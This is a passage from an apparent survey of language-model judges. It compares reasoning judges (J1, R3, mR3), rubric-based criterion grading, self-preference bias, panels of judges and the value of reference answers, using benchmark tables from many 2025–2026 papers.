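A judge has less to work out when a request is open-ended. When comparing answers to a question about protective equipment for electrical work, J1 chose the more concise one, which also kept to the user's request to cover only qualified workers. J1 did not write a reference answer, and someone who wanted more detail might have chosen differently.

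### R3: reasoning from a rubric

J1 has to come up with its own criteria. In *R3*, Anugraha, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained judges that take their criteria from the user, as Prometheus does. They call R3 "rubric-agnostic", meaning that it accepts any rubric. Its input is a task, one or two answers and a rubric, with no field for a reference answer. R3 writes its reasoning, then a short explanation and a score, which can be a rating from 1 to 5, a choice between two answers, or true or false.

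The researchers built the training data in four steps.

1. They collected more than four million examples from 45 sources, including SummEval and the Feedback Collection, and chose 20,000 that differed from one another.
2. GPT-4.1 mini wrote rubrics for rating tasks that had none. Templates supplied the rubrics for comparisons and true-or-false tasks.
3. DeepSeek-R1 graded every example by its rubric, and the researchers kept its reasoning. GPT-4.1 mini shortened traces of more than 4,096 tokens.
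4. They discarded the examples that DeepSeek-R1 had graded incorrectly, which left about 14,000.

They also made a smaller set of 4,000 examples by removing those that a small Qwen model got right in all five attempts without reasoning. R3 then learned to reproduce DeepSeek-R1's traces token by token. Because of the fourth step, R3 never trains on the cases that DeepSeek-R1 got wrong, which probably include many of the hardest ones.

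Anugraha and colleagues tested R3 on RM-Bench, which measures how well a judge detects small differences in content and ignores differences in style. With R3, the overall accuracy of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model rose from 81.5% to 84.0%. Its accuracy rose from 88.0% to 93.8% on mathematics and from 70.7% to 79.1% on code, but fell from 76.4% to 73.4% on chat and from 91.0% to 89.5% on safety.

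The results on short news summaries were also mixed. R3 usually ranked summaries by coherence better than its base model did. But training made all three Qwen3 models less accurate at judging whether a summary was faithful to its article, and the smallest model's accuracy dropped from 75.9% to 66.7%. DeepSeek-R1, the teacher model, scored only 60.4% on this task, so the R3 models may have learned the weakness from it.

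With a less compute-intensive form of fine-tuning, the 14B judge scored 83.5% on RM-Bench when trained on the full data, 76.3% without rubrics and 71.2% without reasoning traces. Anugraha and colleagues take the last figure as evidence that reasoning data matters. However, the same model scored 81.5% before any of this training, so teaching it to answer without reasoning lowered its score by about 10 points. Much of the benefit of the traces was therefore that they preserved an ability the model already had.

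### mR3: the same method in 72 languages

Anugraha, Hung and colleagues (2025) extended the method to other languages in *MR3*. The teacher was GPT-OSS-120B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. It graded each example three times, once with everything in English, once with the instructions and rubric in the language of the input, and once with its reasoning in that language too. The researchers kept only the examples it graded correctly all three times. They then removed those that a smaller version of the teacher could solve consistently, and selected 100,000 of the rest.

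R3 trained its judges on the easiest examples first, which worked better than the other orders it tried. It also found reinforcement learning less effective than imitation in its setting. J1's results favor reinforcement learning, but the two projects used different data and base models, so their results don't settle which method is better.

The 14B version of mR3 averaged 85.0% on four tests that involve choosing between answers, compared with 84.1% for its much larger teacher and 83.9% for Qwen3-14B before training. The extra languages mattered on a 23-language version of RewardBench, where the English-trained R3 scored 88.1%, slightly below the untrained model's 88.5%, and mR3 scored 89.2%.

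Judges still did best when they reasoned in English, but reasoning in the user's own language improved the most. Native speakers of 12 languages rated the factual correctness of this reasoning on a scale of 1 to 3, giving mR3 an average of 2.78 and the untrained model 2.06. This improvement may matter more than one point of accuracy to a developer whose users need to read the explanations.

### Gains from training and gains from the base model

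RM-Bench is the best benchmark for comparing J1 and R3 because both papers report their base models' scores on it. The last column gives the share of the base model's errors that training removed.

| Base model | Judge | Before training | After training | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | J1 | 54.0% | 73.4% | 42% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | J1 | 69.5% | 82.7% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | R3 | 58.9% | 75.2% | 40% |
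| Qwen3-4B | R3 | 74.0% | 80.6% | 25% |
| Qwen3-8B | R3 | 72.4% | 81.4% | 33% |
| Qwen3-14B | R3 | 81.5% | 84.0% | 14% |
| Qwen3-32B | J1 | 88.1% | 90.3% | 18% |

Training removed about 40% of the errors made by the first three base models, which were not built to reason at length. The Qwen3 models, which were built for this, gained less. This is partly because they started out more accurate, but training also removed a smaller share of their errors. For most developers, switching to a newer base model would improve accuracy more than training an old one. Qwen3-14B without extra training is about as accurate as the trained 70B Llama judge.

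Training can still make a reasoning model much more accurate as a judge on some tests. On PPE Correctness, J1's training raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 66.5% to 76.8%. All these tests use fixed sets of answers, so they don't measure how accurate the judges would be on answers from a policy trained to maximize their scores.

### Reasoning models as judges of translations and summaries

The largest gains from reasoning are in mathematics and code, where a judge can work out the answer. *DeepSeek-R1 vs. o3-mini* (Larionov, Takeshita and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reasoning also helps judges evaluate translations and summaries. The judges used G-Eval's prompts for the summaries in SummEval, and listed the errors and their severity for translations. None of the judges had been trained specifically to grade.

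The table shows correlations with human ratings, using Kendall correlation for the four qualities of summaries and Pearson correlation for English-to-German translation.

| Judge | Reasoning | Coherence | Consistency | Relevance | Fluency | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 0.462 | 0.331 | 0.446 | 0.356 | 0.490 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 0.381 | 0.565 | 0.303 | 0.157 | 0.364 |
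| Qwen2.5-32B | No | 0.372 | 0.449 | 0.404 | 0.348 | 0.521 |
| Qwen-32B distilled from R1 | Yes | 0.293 | 0.540 | 0.304 | 0.281 | 0.388 |
| GPT-4o-mini | No | 0.321 | 0.430 | 0.370 | 0.263 | 0.410 |
| o3-mini, high effort | Yes | 0.482 | 0.242 | 0.311 | 0.311 | 0.577 |

The effect of reasoning depended on both the model and the quality being scored. In the DeepSeek and Qwen rows, reasoning helped with consistency, which requires checking a summary's facts against the article, and hurt with qualities that depend more on overall impression. But o3-mini shows almost the reverse, with a large gain in coherence and a large loss in consistency. A 70B Llama model distilled from R1 also did worse on consistency than its non-reasoning counterpart.

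The models in these pairs differ in more than reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 had additional training that V3 did not, and Larionov and colleagues only assume that GPT-4o-mini is the closest match for o3-mini, because OpenAI has not published the size of either model. Comparing o3-mini with itself at different effort settings avoids these differences. Going from low to high effort raised its correlation for English-to-German translation from 0.471 to 0.577, but left its average on SummEval almost unchanged (0.335 and 0.337).

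Larionov and colleagues also measured whether longer traces went with smaller errors. For o3-mini at high effort they did, but only weakly, with correlations of −0.12 for translations and −0.16 for summaries. Length was more closely related to the score itself, with a correlation of −0.47 for translations, so the model tended to write more about translations it scored lower, whether or not people agreed with the score.

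### When longer reasoning stops helping

*Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares Qwen3 models with their reasoning switched on and off, which avoids having to match two different models. It tests three sizes, up to 8 billion parameters, on JudgeBench, RewardBench and RewardBench 2. Reasoning helped most in mathematics and coding. On safety and knowledge it helped little and sometimes lowered accuracy. The larger models had less to gain because they were already more accurate without reasoning.

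Zhang and colleagues read individual cases and found that reasoning helped when a judge had to check intermediate steps and made no difference when the better answer was obvious. It did harm when the judge brought in considerations irrelevant to the request, which fits R3's losses on chat and safety.

They propose a router, a small model that decides for each pair whether the judge should reason. It learns from pairs where both modes have already given a verdict, and it maximizes accuracy while keeping the average number of tokens within a budget. A router trained on one mix of requests may overspend on another, so training gives extra weight to the pairs where it does badly or spends a lot. For accuracy, the weight of pair i is proportional to

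exp((r̄ − rᵢ) / τ)

where rᵢ is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, r̄ is the average, and τ sets how strong the effect is. With τ = 1, a wrong verdict counts about 2.7 times as much as a right one.

Even in mathematics, more reasoning can make a small judge less accurate. In *SLMJury*, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model graded solutions to GSM-Plus, a set of altered school mathematics word problems. Its accuracy fell from 96.0% with a limit of 10 output tokens to 85.5% with a limit of 8,192. Most of the additional errors were on solutions with plausible steps and a wrong final answer, which the judge accepted after following the steps.

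A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model improved from 71.4% to 94.6% with the longer limit on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. The type of task may explain the difference. Another possible explanation is that Qwen2.5, unlike Qwen3, was not trained to reason at length, so its long traces may be worse.

*ThinknCheck* (2026) tested a 1-billion-parameter model that checks claims against documents. The researchers sorted the model's verdicts into ten groups by length of reasoning, and the middle groups were the most accurate. With very short reasoning, the model accepted claims too easily, often because they shared words with the document. With very long reasoning, it rejected too many claims that the document supported. But the model also wrote more about harder claims, so a strict length limit would not necessarily improve its accuracy.

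## Grading one rubric criterion at a time

Prometheus and R3 read a whole rubric and return one score, so the judge decides how much each part of the rubric counts. Many newer evaluations take that decision away from the judge. Each prompt has its own list of criteria, and each criterion has a weight. The judge answers yes or no on each one, and software computes the weighted share that the output meets:

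score = Σ wⱼvⱼ / Σ wⱼ

Here wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and vⱼ is 1 if the judge says yes and 0 if it says no.

### How one verdict moves the total

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a walking tour for elderly people, which should have rest breaks and an accessible route even if the user doesn't ask for them. A rubric for a two-hour tour might have four criteria. The table gives the correct verdicts on these criteria for two made-up plans.

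| Criterion | Weight | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The route avoids stairs and steep hills | 5 | No | Yes |
| The plan includes places to sit and rest | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| The tour fits into two hours | 2 | Yes | No |
| The plan lists the stops in walking order | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Score | | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Plan A crosses a footbridge with two flights of stairs. If the judge misses the stairs, plan A's score doubles to 1.0 and it beats plan B. A wrong verdict on the order of the stops would change the score by only 0.1.

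If a judge gets each verdict right 90% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it gets all four right only 66% of the time. The standard deviation of the error in the total score is √(e(1 − e) Σ wⱼ²), where e is the error rate and the weights wⱼ add up to 1. This is 0.17 for this rubric, and would be 0.15 with four equal weights and 0.09 with ten. Mistakes therefore partly average out over a long list of criteria, unless one criterion carries most of the weight or the judge misreads the output and gets several criteria wrong at once.

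Weights can also be negative. HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with more than 48,000 criteria, subtracts points for faults such as being too wordy. The judge isn't given the weights and has to answer yes when the fault is present, so a good answer should get a no on these criteria.

Instructions to the judge differ on borderline cases. The prompt in *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) tells the judge to answer no when a criterion is only partly met, while *Autorubric* (2026) allows a third verdict for criteria that the judge can't assess.

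### One criterion per call or the whole list

Judging each criterion in a separate call takes more compute than judging the whole list at once. Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested in *RubricEval* whether separate calls are more accurate. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on criteria the output meets and its accuracy on criteria the output fails, so guessing scores 50%.

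| Method | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Whole list, verdicts only | 63.4% | 61.0% |
| Whole list, reasoning first | 70.4% | 69.9% |
| One criterion, verdict only | 75.5% | 69.0% |
| One criterion, reasoning first | 82.2% | 77.4% |

The test probably exaggerates the advantage of grading each criterion in a separate call. To build it, Pan and colleagues had four judges grade whole lists and kept only the criteria on which the judges disagreed, so it contains many criteria that whole-list grading handles badly. The labels also came from models that judged the criteria one at a time, although people agreed with 85% of a sample of those labels.

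*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used human labels instead. Putting several criteria in one call made little consistent difference on research reports averaging about 7,000 tokens. On records of coding agents' work, averaging about 49,000 tokens, all six judges did worse with four or five criteria per call, often by more than 10 points. Separate calls therefore seem most worthwhile when the evidence is spread over a long output.

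With one criterion per call, the best judges were about as accurate as people. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached a balanced accuracy of 94.7% on the research reports, compared with 94.5% for human annotators, and GPT-5.4 reached 89.4% on the coding records, compared with 90.5% for human annotators. But Peng and colleagues had first removed about 6% of the criteria as ambiguous or impossible to verify, and rubrics in everyday use will contain some criteria like these.

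### Rubrics written by models and by people

Even a judge that applies a rubric perfectly can give a wrong score if the rubric contains the wrong criteria. To measure this effect, Zhang and colleagues kept the judge the same and varied who wrote the rubric.

RubricBench has 1,147 pairs of answers from existing datasets, with known human preferences. The researchers favored difficult pairs, including ones where the worse answer is at least 1.5 times as long or has better formatting. Two annotators wrote yes-or-no criteria for each prompt without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer merged their lists. Most of the final rubrics have four to six criteria.

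Each judge then chose the better answer with no rubric, with a rubric it had written from the prompt, and with the human rubric. These are the accuracies:

| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
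| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Judges were 22 to 28 points more accurate with human rubrics than with their own. For every judge except DeepSeek, a self-written rubric added less than seven points over using no rubric. Writing more criteria didn't help. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8% when it sampled 32 rubrics instead of four. With only two human criteria per prompt, it reached 64.5%.

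Across five methods of generating them, model-written rubrics included only 26% to 54% of the human criteria, and 54% to 76% of the model-written criteria matched no human criterion. Zhang and colleagues call the unmatched criteria hallucinations, though some may have been reasonable.

In one example, a user asks for Java code that converts every SQL query into a MongoDB query. The human-written rubric requires the answer to acknowledge that covering all cases is unrealistic and specify which ones it supports. The model-written rubric instead requires particular software libraries and design patterns. With that rubric, the judge preferred an answer that falsely claimed to handle every case over one that was honest about its limits.

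The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary prompts, because RubricBench favors pairs that mislead judges. Some of the gap reflects human conventions that the prompts don't state. On safety prompts, Gemini 3 Flash was right 25% of the time with its own rubric and 91% with the human one. When to refuse a request is partly a policy decision, and a judge can't work out someone else's policy from the request alone.

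### Correct rubrics that the judge misapplies

Even with human rubrics, the judges chose the wrong answer in 15% to 27% of pairs. In one case the rubric required a complete replacement for a piece of code. The judge noted that one answer supplied only a fragment, then chose that answer because it explained the problem better. If software adds up the verdicts, a judge can't override them in this way. But the software can't correct a wrong verdict, and it can't separate two answers when both meet every criterion, as also happened.

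Peng and colleagues examined leading judges' wrong verdicts and found two common mistakes. Judges accepted partial evidence as full satisfaction, and they added requirements that the criterion didn't contain. In one example of the first mistake, the criterion was that a coding agent must not quote or paraphrase its hidden instructions, which included never revealing secret keys. The agent correctly refused to print a key but told the user about that instruction. The judge marked the criterion as met because the agent had kept the key secret.

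A stricter prompt does not help every model. Requiring that a criterion be met explicitly and completely raised Qwen3.5-27B's score on coding records by 11.8 points but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2.

### When changing the rubric barely changes the score

*PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) treats a rubric as a measurement specification, so that the same judge measures something different when given a different rubric. This requires the judge to follow the rubric, but *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) found signs that judges of mathematical proofs do so only partly.

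Five models wrote proofs for 272 university-level problems, and experts graded the proofs on a six-level scale from 0 to 1. Seven judges then graded the same proofs with two rubrics. The expert rubric accepts any sound proof and lets it skip steps that a specialist would find trivial. The course rubric penalizes proofs that use advanced theorems without deriving them. Both rubrics describe score levels rather than separate yes-or-no criteria.

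GPT-5.2 Pro, the best judge, gave scores that had a Pearson correlation with the human scores of 0.69 under the expert rubric and 0.67 under the course rubric, with average errors of 0.13 and 0.14 respectively. Gonzalez and colleagues conclude that the model largely applies its own standard for a correct proof instead of following the instructions.

This conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. The experts graded only with the expert rubric, so nobody knows how far scores should have fallen under the course rubric. If few proofs relied on forbidden theorems, a judge that followed the course rubric perfectly would also have changed few scores. The scores did fall a little, for example from an average of 0.957 to 0.926 for Gemini 3.0 Pro's proofs. A better test would have people grade the same proofs with both rubrics.

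The large gains from human rubrics in RubricBench show that rubrics do affect judges' decisions. The effect may be larger when a rubric adds a requirement the judge would otherwise miss than when it penalizes work the judge would otherwise mark correct, but neither experiment tested this directly.

### Self-preference on checkable criteria

In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested whether models favor their own outputs even when each criterion is a yes-or-no question that software can check. Twelve models both wrote outputs and judged them. Some criteria came from IFEval, such as "no commas". Others were LiveCodeBench tests for computer programs, and the judge had to work out whether a program would pass each one. Software determined the correct verdicts.

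The researchers looked only at criteria that an output had failed, and measured how often the judge wrongly marked them as met. They divided this rate for the judge's own outputs by its average rate for outputs from unrelated models. If a judge wrongly passes 15% of its own failures and an average of 10% of unrelated models' failures, the ratio is 1.5.

On IFEval, 11 of the 12 judges had a ratio above 1, but most were close to 1 and only two were statistically significant. The clearer of these was Qwen3-235B, at 1.30. GPT-5 had the highest ratio, 1.47, but its confidence interval, 0.48 to 2.53, includes 1. The effects on LiveCodeBench were much larger: 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 6.0 for GPT-OSS-120B and 20.2 for GPT-5.

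GPT-5's ratio is so high partly because it was 97% accurate overall and rarely made mistakes about other models' programs. The errors in its own programs might also be harder to spot. To test this, Pombal and colleagues grouped programs by how difficult they were to judge. GPT-5's ratio was between 7 and 15 in the three harder groups and zero in the easiest, so difficulty explains only some of the effect.

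A model that misunderstands a problem when it writes a program may misunderstand it again when it judges the program, which would raise the ratio even if the model didn't favor its own style. Among nine open models, however, the ratio on LiveCodeBench was 1.88 for outputs the judge recognized as its own and 0.72 for those it didn't. This suggests that repeated misunderstanding isn't the whole explanation, though it may still contribute.

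HealthBench has no program to determine the right verdicts, so the researchers compared each judge's verdicts with the majority verdict of five large judges. After they adjusted for general leniency, GPT-5 gave its own responses 4.6 extra points out of 100, and the small model Gemma 3 4B gave its own 10.9. Four points could change the order of leading models. This bias toward a judge's own responses was stronger for criteria with negative weights and for subjects such as communication and emergency referrals.

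On IFEval, judges showed slightly more self-preference when they graded criteria one at a time than when they graded them all together. Pombal and colleagues suggest that a narrow question makes a judge more likely to accept a failure in its own output. Both methods showed much less self-preference than pairwise comparison. The increase is small compared with the accuracy that separate calls can add on long outputs, so it is a reason to use a judge from another model family rather than to grade all the criteria in one call.

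### Three ways to read a verdict

Grading ten criteria separately for each of 1,000 outputs takes 10,000 verdicts, so compute matters. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of getting a verdict from small Qwen3 models.

The simplest way to grade a criterion is to let the model write its verdict. Software can instead read the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next token and compute P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)). If "Yes" has a probability of 0.06 and "No" has 0.02, the result is 0.75, even though the model would most likely have written something else.

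The third method is a probe, a small linear model applied to hidden states, as in *Calibrating LLM Judges*. It computes a weighted sum, a·h + b, from the hidden state h at the last token of the prompt, then converts the sum into a probability that the output meets the criterion. Training adjusts only a and b.

The table shows agreement with GPT-4o's verdicts on two datasets, where 1 is perfect agreement. PointRubric covers general prompts, and its figures are accuracies weighted by the importance of each criterion. The figures for the science dataset are macro-F1, which scores each of the two verdicts on missed and false detections and averages the two scores.

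| Model size | PointRubric, written | PointRubric, token probability | PointRubric, probe | Science, written | Science, token probability | Science, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.370 | 0.582 | 0.802 | 0.413 | 0.433 | 0.793 |
| 1.7B | 0.518 | 0.766 | 0.875 | 0.443 | 0.449 | 0.835 |
| 4B | 0.790 | 0.893 | 0.913 | 0.496 | 0.738 | 0.851 |
| 8B | 0.888 | 0.907 | 0.914 | 0.609 | 0.756 | 0.864 |

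The probe did best at every model size, and its lead was largest for the smallest models. Xie and colleagues conclude that small models contain useful information about whether an output meets a criterion, but that the text they generate doesn't reliably reflect it.

However, the probe was the only method in the table trained on GPT-4o's verdicts, so part of its advantage may be that it learned how strict GPT-4o is. When the researchers fine-tuned the whole 1.7B model on GPT-4o's verdicts, its written verdicts reached 0.902 on PointRubric, better than the probe's 0.875. On the science data they reached only 0.708, well below the probe's 0.835, so this training doesn't explain the whole difference. The science probe also dropped to 0.741 on answers from models not in its training data.

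All of these figures measure agreement with another judge. When people checked 600 of GPT-4o's verdicts on PointRubric, weighted agreement was 90.9%, so a probe can learn GPT-4o's mistakes along with its correct verdicts.

Training the probe for use as a reward required verdicts on 500 responses, which cost about $2.43. In one training run, the 1.7B probe took 2.3 hours of judging time, compared with 25.0 hours for written verdicts from the 8B model. The whole run finished only 1.26 times faster, because judging ran in parallel and other work took most of the time. The two judges also differ in model size, not just method. Reading token probabilities from the 1.7B model should take about as little time as the probe, since neither method generates text.

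### Shared mistakes and panels of judges

A developer who doesn't trust one judge can take a majority vote among several. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is still right only 80% of the time.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested whether very different kinds of judge make different mistakes. They compared three language model judges, from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, with two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return probabilities instead of text. The judges graded 5,003 output-criterion pairs from seven benchmarks with human labels. Some criteria were yes-or-no, and others had several levels.

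Jev graded everything for about six cents, while the language models cost 29 to 325 times as much. Across 27 accuracy comparisons, Jev was significantly better in four and significantly worse in four. The Decider was better in eight and worse in five.

To measure shared mistakes, Rao and Callison-Burch took the 84 wrong answers in which Jev was most confident, 12 from each of seven sets of multi-level criteria. The language models gave the same wrong answer in 96.0% of their verdicts on these items. If the mistakes were independent, the expected rate would be 50.3%, based on how often each judge gave that wrong answer on other items with the same criterion and human label. The language models also repeated 86.5% of the Decider's confident errors, against 47.9% expected. On HealthBench's yes-or-no criteria, they repeated 44.4% of the Decider's confident errors, against 24.8% expected.

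Some of these apparent errors may be problems with the labels. Of Jev's 72 confident errors on items that several people had rated, 62 were on items where the raters disagreed. On all seven sets, the judges also agreed with one another more than with the human labels. The raters may have followed conventions that the written criteria left out, in which case every judge given those criteria would make the same mistakes. Rewriting the criteria might fix that, but adding judges wouldn't.

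Combining the judges did little to improve accuracy. A panel that used the middle verdict was never significantly more accurate than its best member. Rao and Callison-Burch also tried having a decision model answer first and pass its uncertain cases to a language model. Even when they chose the cutoff for uncertainty after seeing the results, this method beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points with the cheaper language models. It often cost less than half as much as the best language model.

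Panels can still reduce self-preference, but a majority vote can't remove mistakes that most of its members share. In experiments by Pombal and colleagues, a majority vote of judges from five model families lowered GPT-5's ratio on LiveCodeBench from 20.2 to 4.2. On criteria that all 12 models had failed, where the correct verdict is always no, the judges agreed more than chance would predict on which failures to pass (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.31 on IFEval and 0.15 on LiveCodeBench).

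Peng and colleagues found much less overlap. The mistakes of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by an average of 16% on research reports and 21% on coding records. If overlap means the share of items missed by at least one of two judges that both missed, judges this accurate would overlap by only about 4% and 7% by chance. So these judges also shared more mistakes than chance predicts, but many of their mistakes were not shared, and a vote could correct those. The clearer criteria and carefully checked labels may explain why the overlap was lower than in the comparison with decision models.

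Judges from different companies, or even of different designs, may therefore still make the same mistakes. Before paying for a panel, a developer can measure how often the judges' mistakes overlap on a sample with human labels. That sample should include criteria on which the judges agree, because checking only their disagreements would miss every mistake they all make.

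## What a judge misses without a reference answer

Judges often share mistakes with one another, and a judge can also share a mistake with the model it grades. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) includes an accounting question that shows how. A business leases telephones for two years from April 1, 2023, paying $3,000 at the start, $9,000 after one year and $9,000 at the end. The task is to find the lease expense for 2023. The payments average $10,500 a year, so the expense for the nine months from April to December is $7,875.

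Suppose a model answers $3,000, the cash paid in 2023. A judge with the reference answer, $7,875, only has to compare the two numbers. Without the reference, it has to apply the accounting rule and do the calculation itself. If it also treats the cash paid as the expense, it will accept the wrong answer and reject the right one.

### A limit on grading by solving

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, turn this problem into a formula. They assume that the judge works out its own answer and accepts another model's answer only if the two match. Let c be the probability that the judge's own answer is right, and k the number of possible answers. The judge then accepts a right answer with probability c. It accepts a wrong answer only if it has made exactly the same mistake, which has probability (1 − c)/(k − 1) if its mistakes fall evenly on all the wrong answers. The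 probability that a right answer scores higher than a wrong one, counting ties as half, is

AUC = ½ × (1 + c − (1 − c)/(k − 1))

A judge that guesses gets an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect judge gets 1. If a judge answers 60% of four-option questions correctly and accepts only answers that match its own, it accepts 60% of right answers and 13% of wrong ones, for an AUC of 0.73. Models trained on similar text tend to make similar mistakes, so the judge accepts more wrong answers and the AUC falls. It is 0.65 if the judge accepts 30% of wrong answers. If the judge accepts 60% of them, the AUC is 0.5 and its verdicts are worthless, even though it still answers most of the questions correctly.

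The assumption is too pessimistic when checking is easier than solving. A judge that couldn't have found the right answer can still recognize a wrong one from an incorrect unit or a single bad step. Chen and colleagues therefore apply the formula only to questions with a single right answer, and only when the judge has no rubric or outside evidence.

A test of the formula used Claude Sonnet as the judge. On research mathematics with five options per question, Sonnet solved 26.7% of the questions itself, barely better than guessing, and its AUC as a judge was 0.489. On factual questions it solved 56.7% and its AUC was 0.735, a little below the formula's limit of 0.783. Both AUCs compare only right and wrong answers to the same question. Without that restriction, the factual AUC would have been 0.855, because a judge can beat chance by giving higher scores to answers to easy questions. The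 only result above the limit came from a test that didn't allow same-question comparisons.

A published benchmark score can overstate how often a judge answers correctly. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Sonnet scored 84.0% on the questions it finished, but 62.6% when unfinished attempts counted as wrong.

### Questions the judge had answered wrongly

Krumdick and colleagues compared how well model judges graded answers to questions they could answer themselves and to questions they couldn't. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200, and experts marked the answers. Five of the models then acted as judges, picking the correct one of two answers. The table shows how closely three of these judges agreed with the experts, measured by Cohen's kappa.

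| Judge | Judge's own attempt | No reference | Its own answer as reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Right | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Right | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Wrong | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | Right | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi-4 | Wrong | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |

Without a reference, all three judges did far worse on the questions they had failed to answer correctly themselves. Other difficulties in grading those questions may explain some of the drop but not most of it, because a human reference brought GPT-4o back to 0.83 and Llama to 0.92. A small model with good references could also grade better than GPT-4o without them.

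Judges passed more of their own wrong answers than of other models' wrong answers, especially when they had no reference or used one they had generated themselves. This could be self-preference, or the judges may have repeated their original mistakes.

### One acceptable answer or many

A reference fixes this problem when only one answer is acceptable, but it can make a judge worse when many answers are. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) kept the judge (Gemini 2.5 Flash) the same and changed its input.

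The test on questions with one answer used 500 pairs of answers from the HaluEval dataset, one right and one made up in each pair. The relevant knowledge was a passage that supports the right answer. The test on texts with many acceptable versions used 310 news summaries in which people had marked the sentences with factual errors. As before, guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

| Task | The judge also saw | Errors flagged | Correct items flagged | Balanced accuracy |
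|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Nothing | 83% | 54% | 0.645 |
| Questions | Relevant knowledge | 85% | 15% | 0.852 |
| Questions | Reference answer | 88% | 4% | 0.919 |
| Summaries | Nothing | 93% | 80% | 0.565 |
| Summaries | Article | 84% | 31% | 0.769 |
| Summaries | Reference summary | 95% | 85% | 0.552 |
| Summaries | Article and reference summary | 93% | 70% | 0.618 |

On the questions, the judge did better with the reference than with the knowledge. About three-quarters of that lead comes from accepting right answers, which the judge can do by matching words because a right answer usually repeats the reference. The share of wrong answers that the judge caught, which Kumar and colleagues consider the fairer comparison, rose only from 85.0% to 88.2%.

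HaluEval may also be an easy test. When the judge saw only the answer, without the question, its balanced accuracy rose from 0.645 to about 0.79. Kumar and colleagues suggest that seeing the question makes the judge form its own answer and reject anything different. But a judge can't tell whether an answer fits a question it hasn't seen, so many of the made-up answers probably contain giveaways.

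On the summaries, giving the judge only the reference summary was no better than giving it nothing to check against. A summary leaves out most of its article, and two good summaries can leave out different things. If a correct sentence mentions something the reference summary omits, the judge finds no support for it and marks it as an error. In the Usain Bolt example, a judge might reject even a correct sentence about Garth Gayle because the human summary doesn't mention him.

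Giving the judge both the article and the reference also removed most of the article's benefit. The judge may have relied on the reference, perhaps because comparing two short summaries is easier than finding the right passage in an article, but this is only a guess. The summary results come from one dataset and one judge, and a small language model decided whether each complaint matched a marked error. Two reruns of the reference conditions gave almost the same figures.

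*To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) found a similar split in decision models such as Jev. Given the known answer as a reference, the model Kev-4B judged 88.0% of JudgeBench pairs correctly. On prompts that test whether an answer follows precise instructions, it was only 28% accurate with a reference, compared with 50% with a checklist. Many different answers can follow the same instructions, and a checklist can describe what they have in common.

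### Too lenient or too strict

Judges without a reference are often too generous. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had 12 judges, including Prometheus 2, rate single answers to a sample of 5,000 prompts. The ratings clustered near the top of the scale, because most answers look good when the judge has no other answer to compare them with.

*Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (Han, Zhou and Yuan, 2026) measured how often judges accept wrong answers, using 755 questions about perovskite solar cells. Software computed the correct answers from 45,441 experimental records. Six systems answered every question, and only 20.4% of their answers were right. Without the correct answers, the small judges Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B accepted 46% and 58% of the wrong ones, respectively. Both judges ranked the worst system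 first, although it looked nothing up and was right only 4.2% of the time.

Claude Opus 5.5 made the opposite mistake more often, rejecting 31% of right answers and accepting 11% of wrong ones. Its kappa with the correct verdicts was 0.557 without the reference and 0.982 with it. When it graded 300 answers again without the reference, 97.3% of its verdicts stayed the same, so a test-retest check would not have revealed these errors.

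Other judges also undervalue right answers. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (Guerra, Qu and Hu, 2026), six judges rated a set of correct answers. They gave a 4 or 5 out of 5 in 73.3% of cases when they had no reference answer and in 97.5% when they had one.

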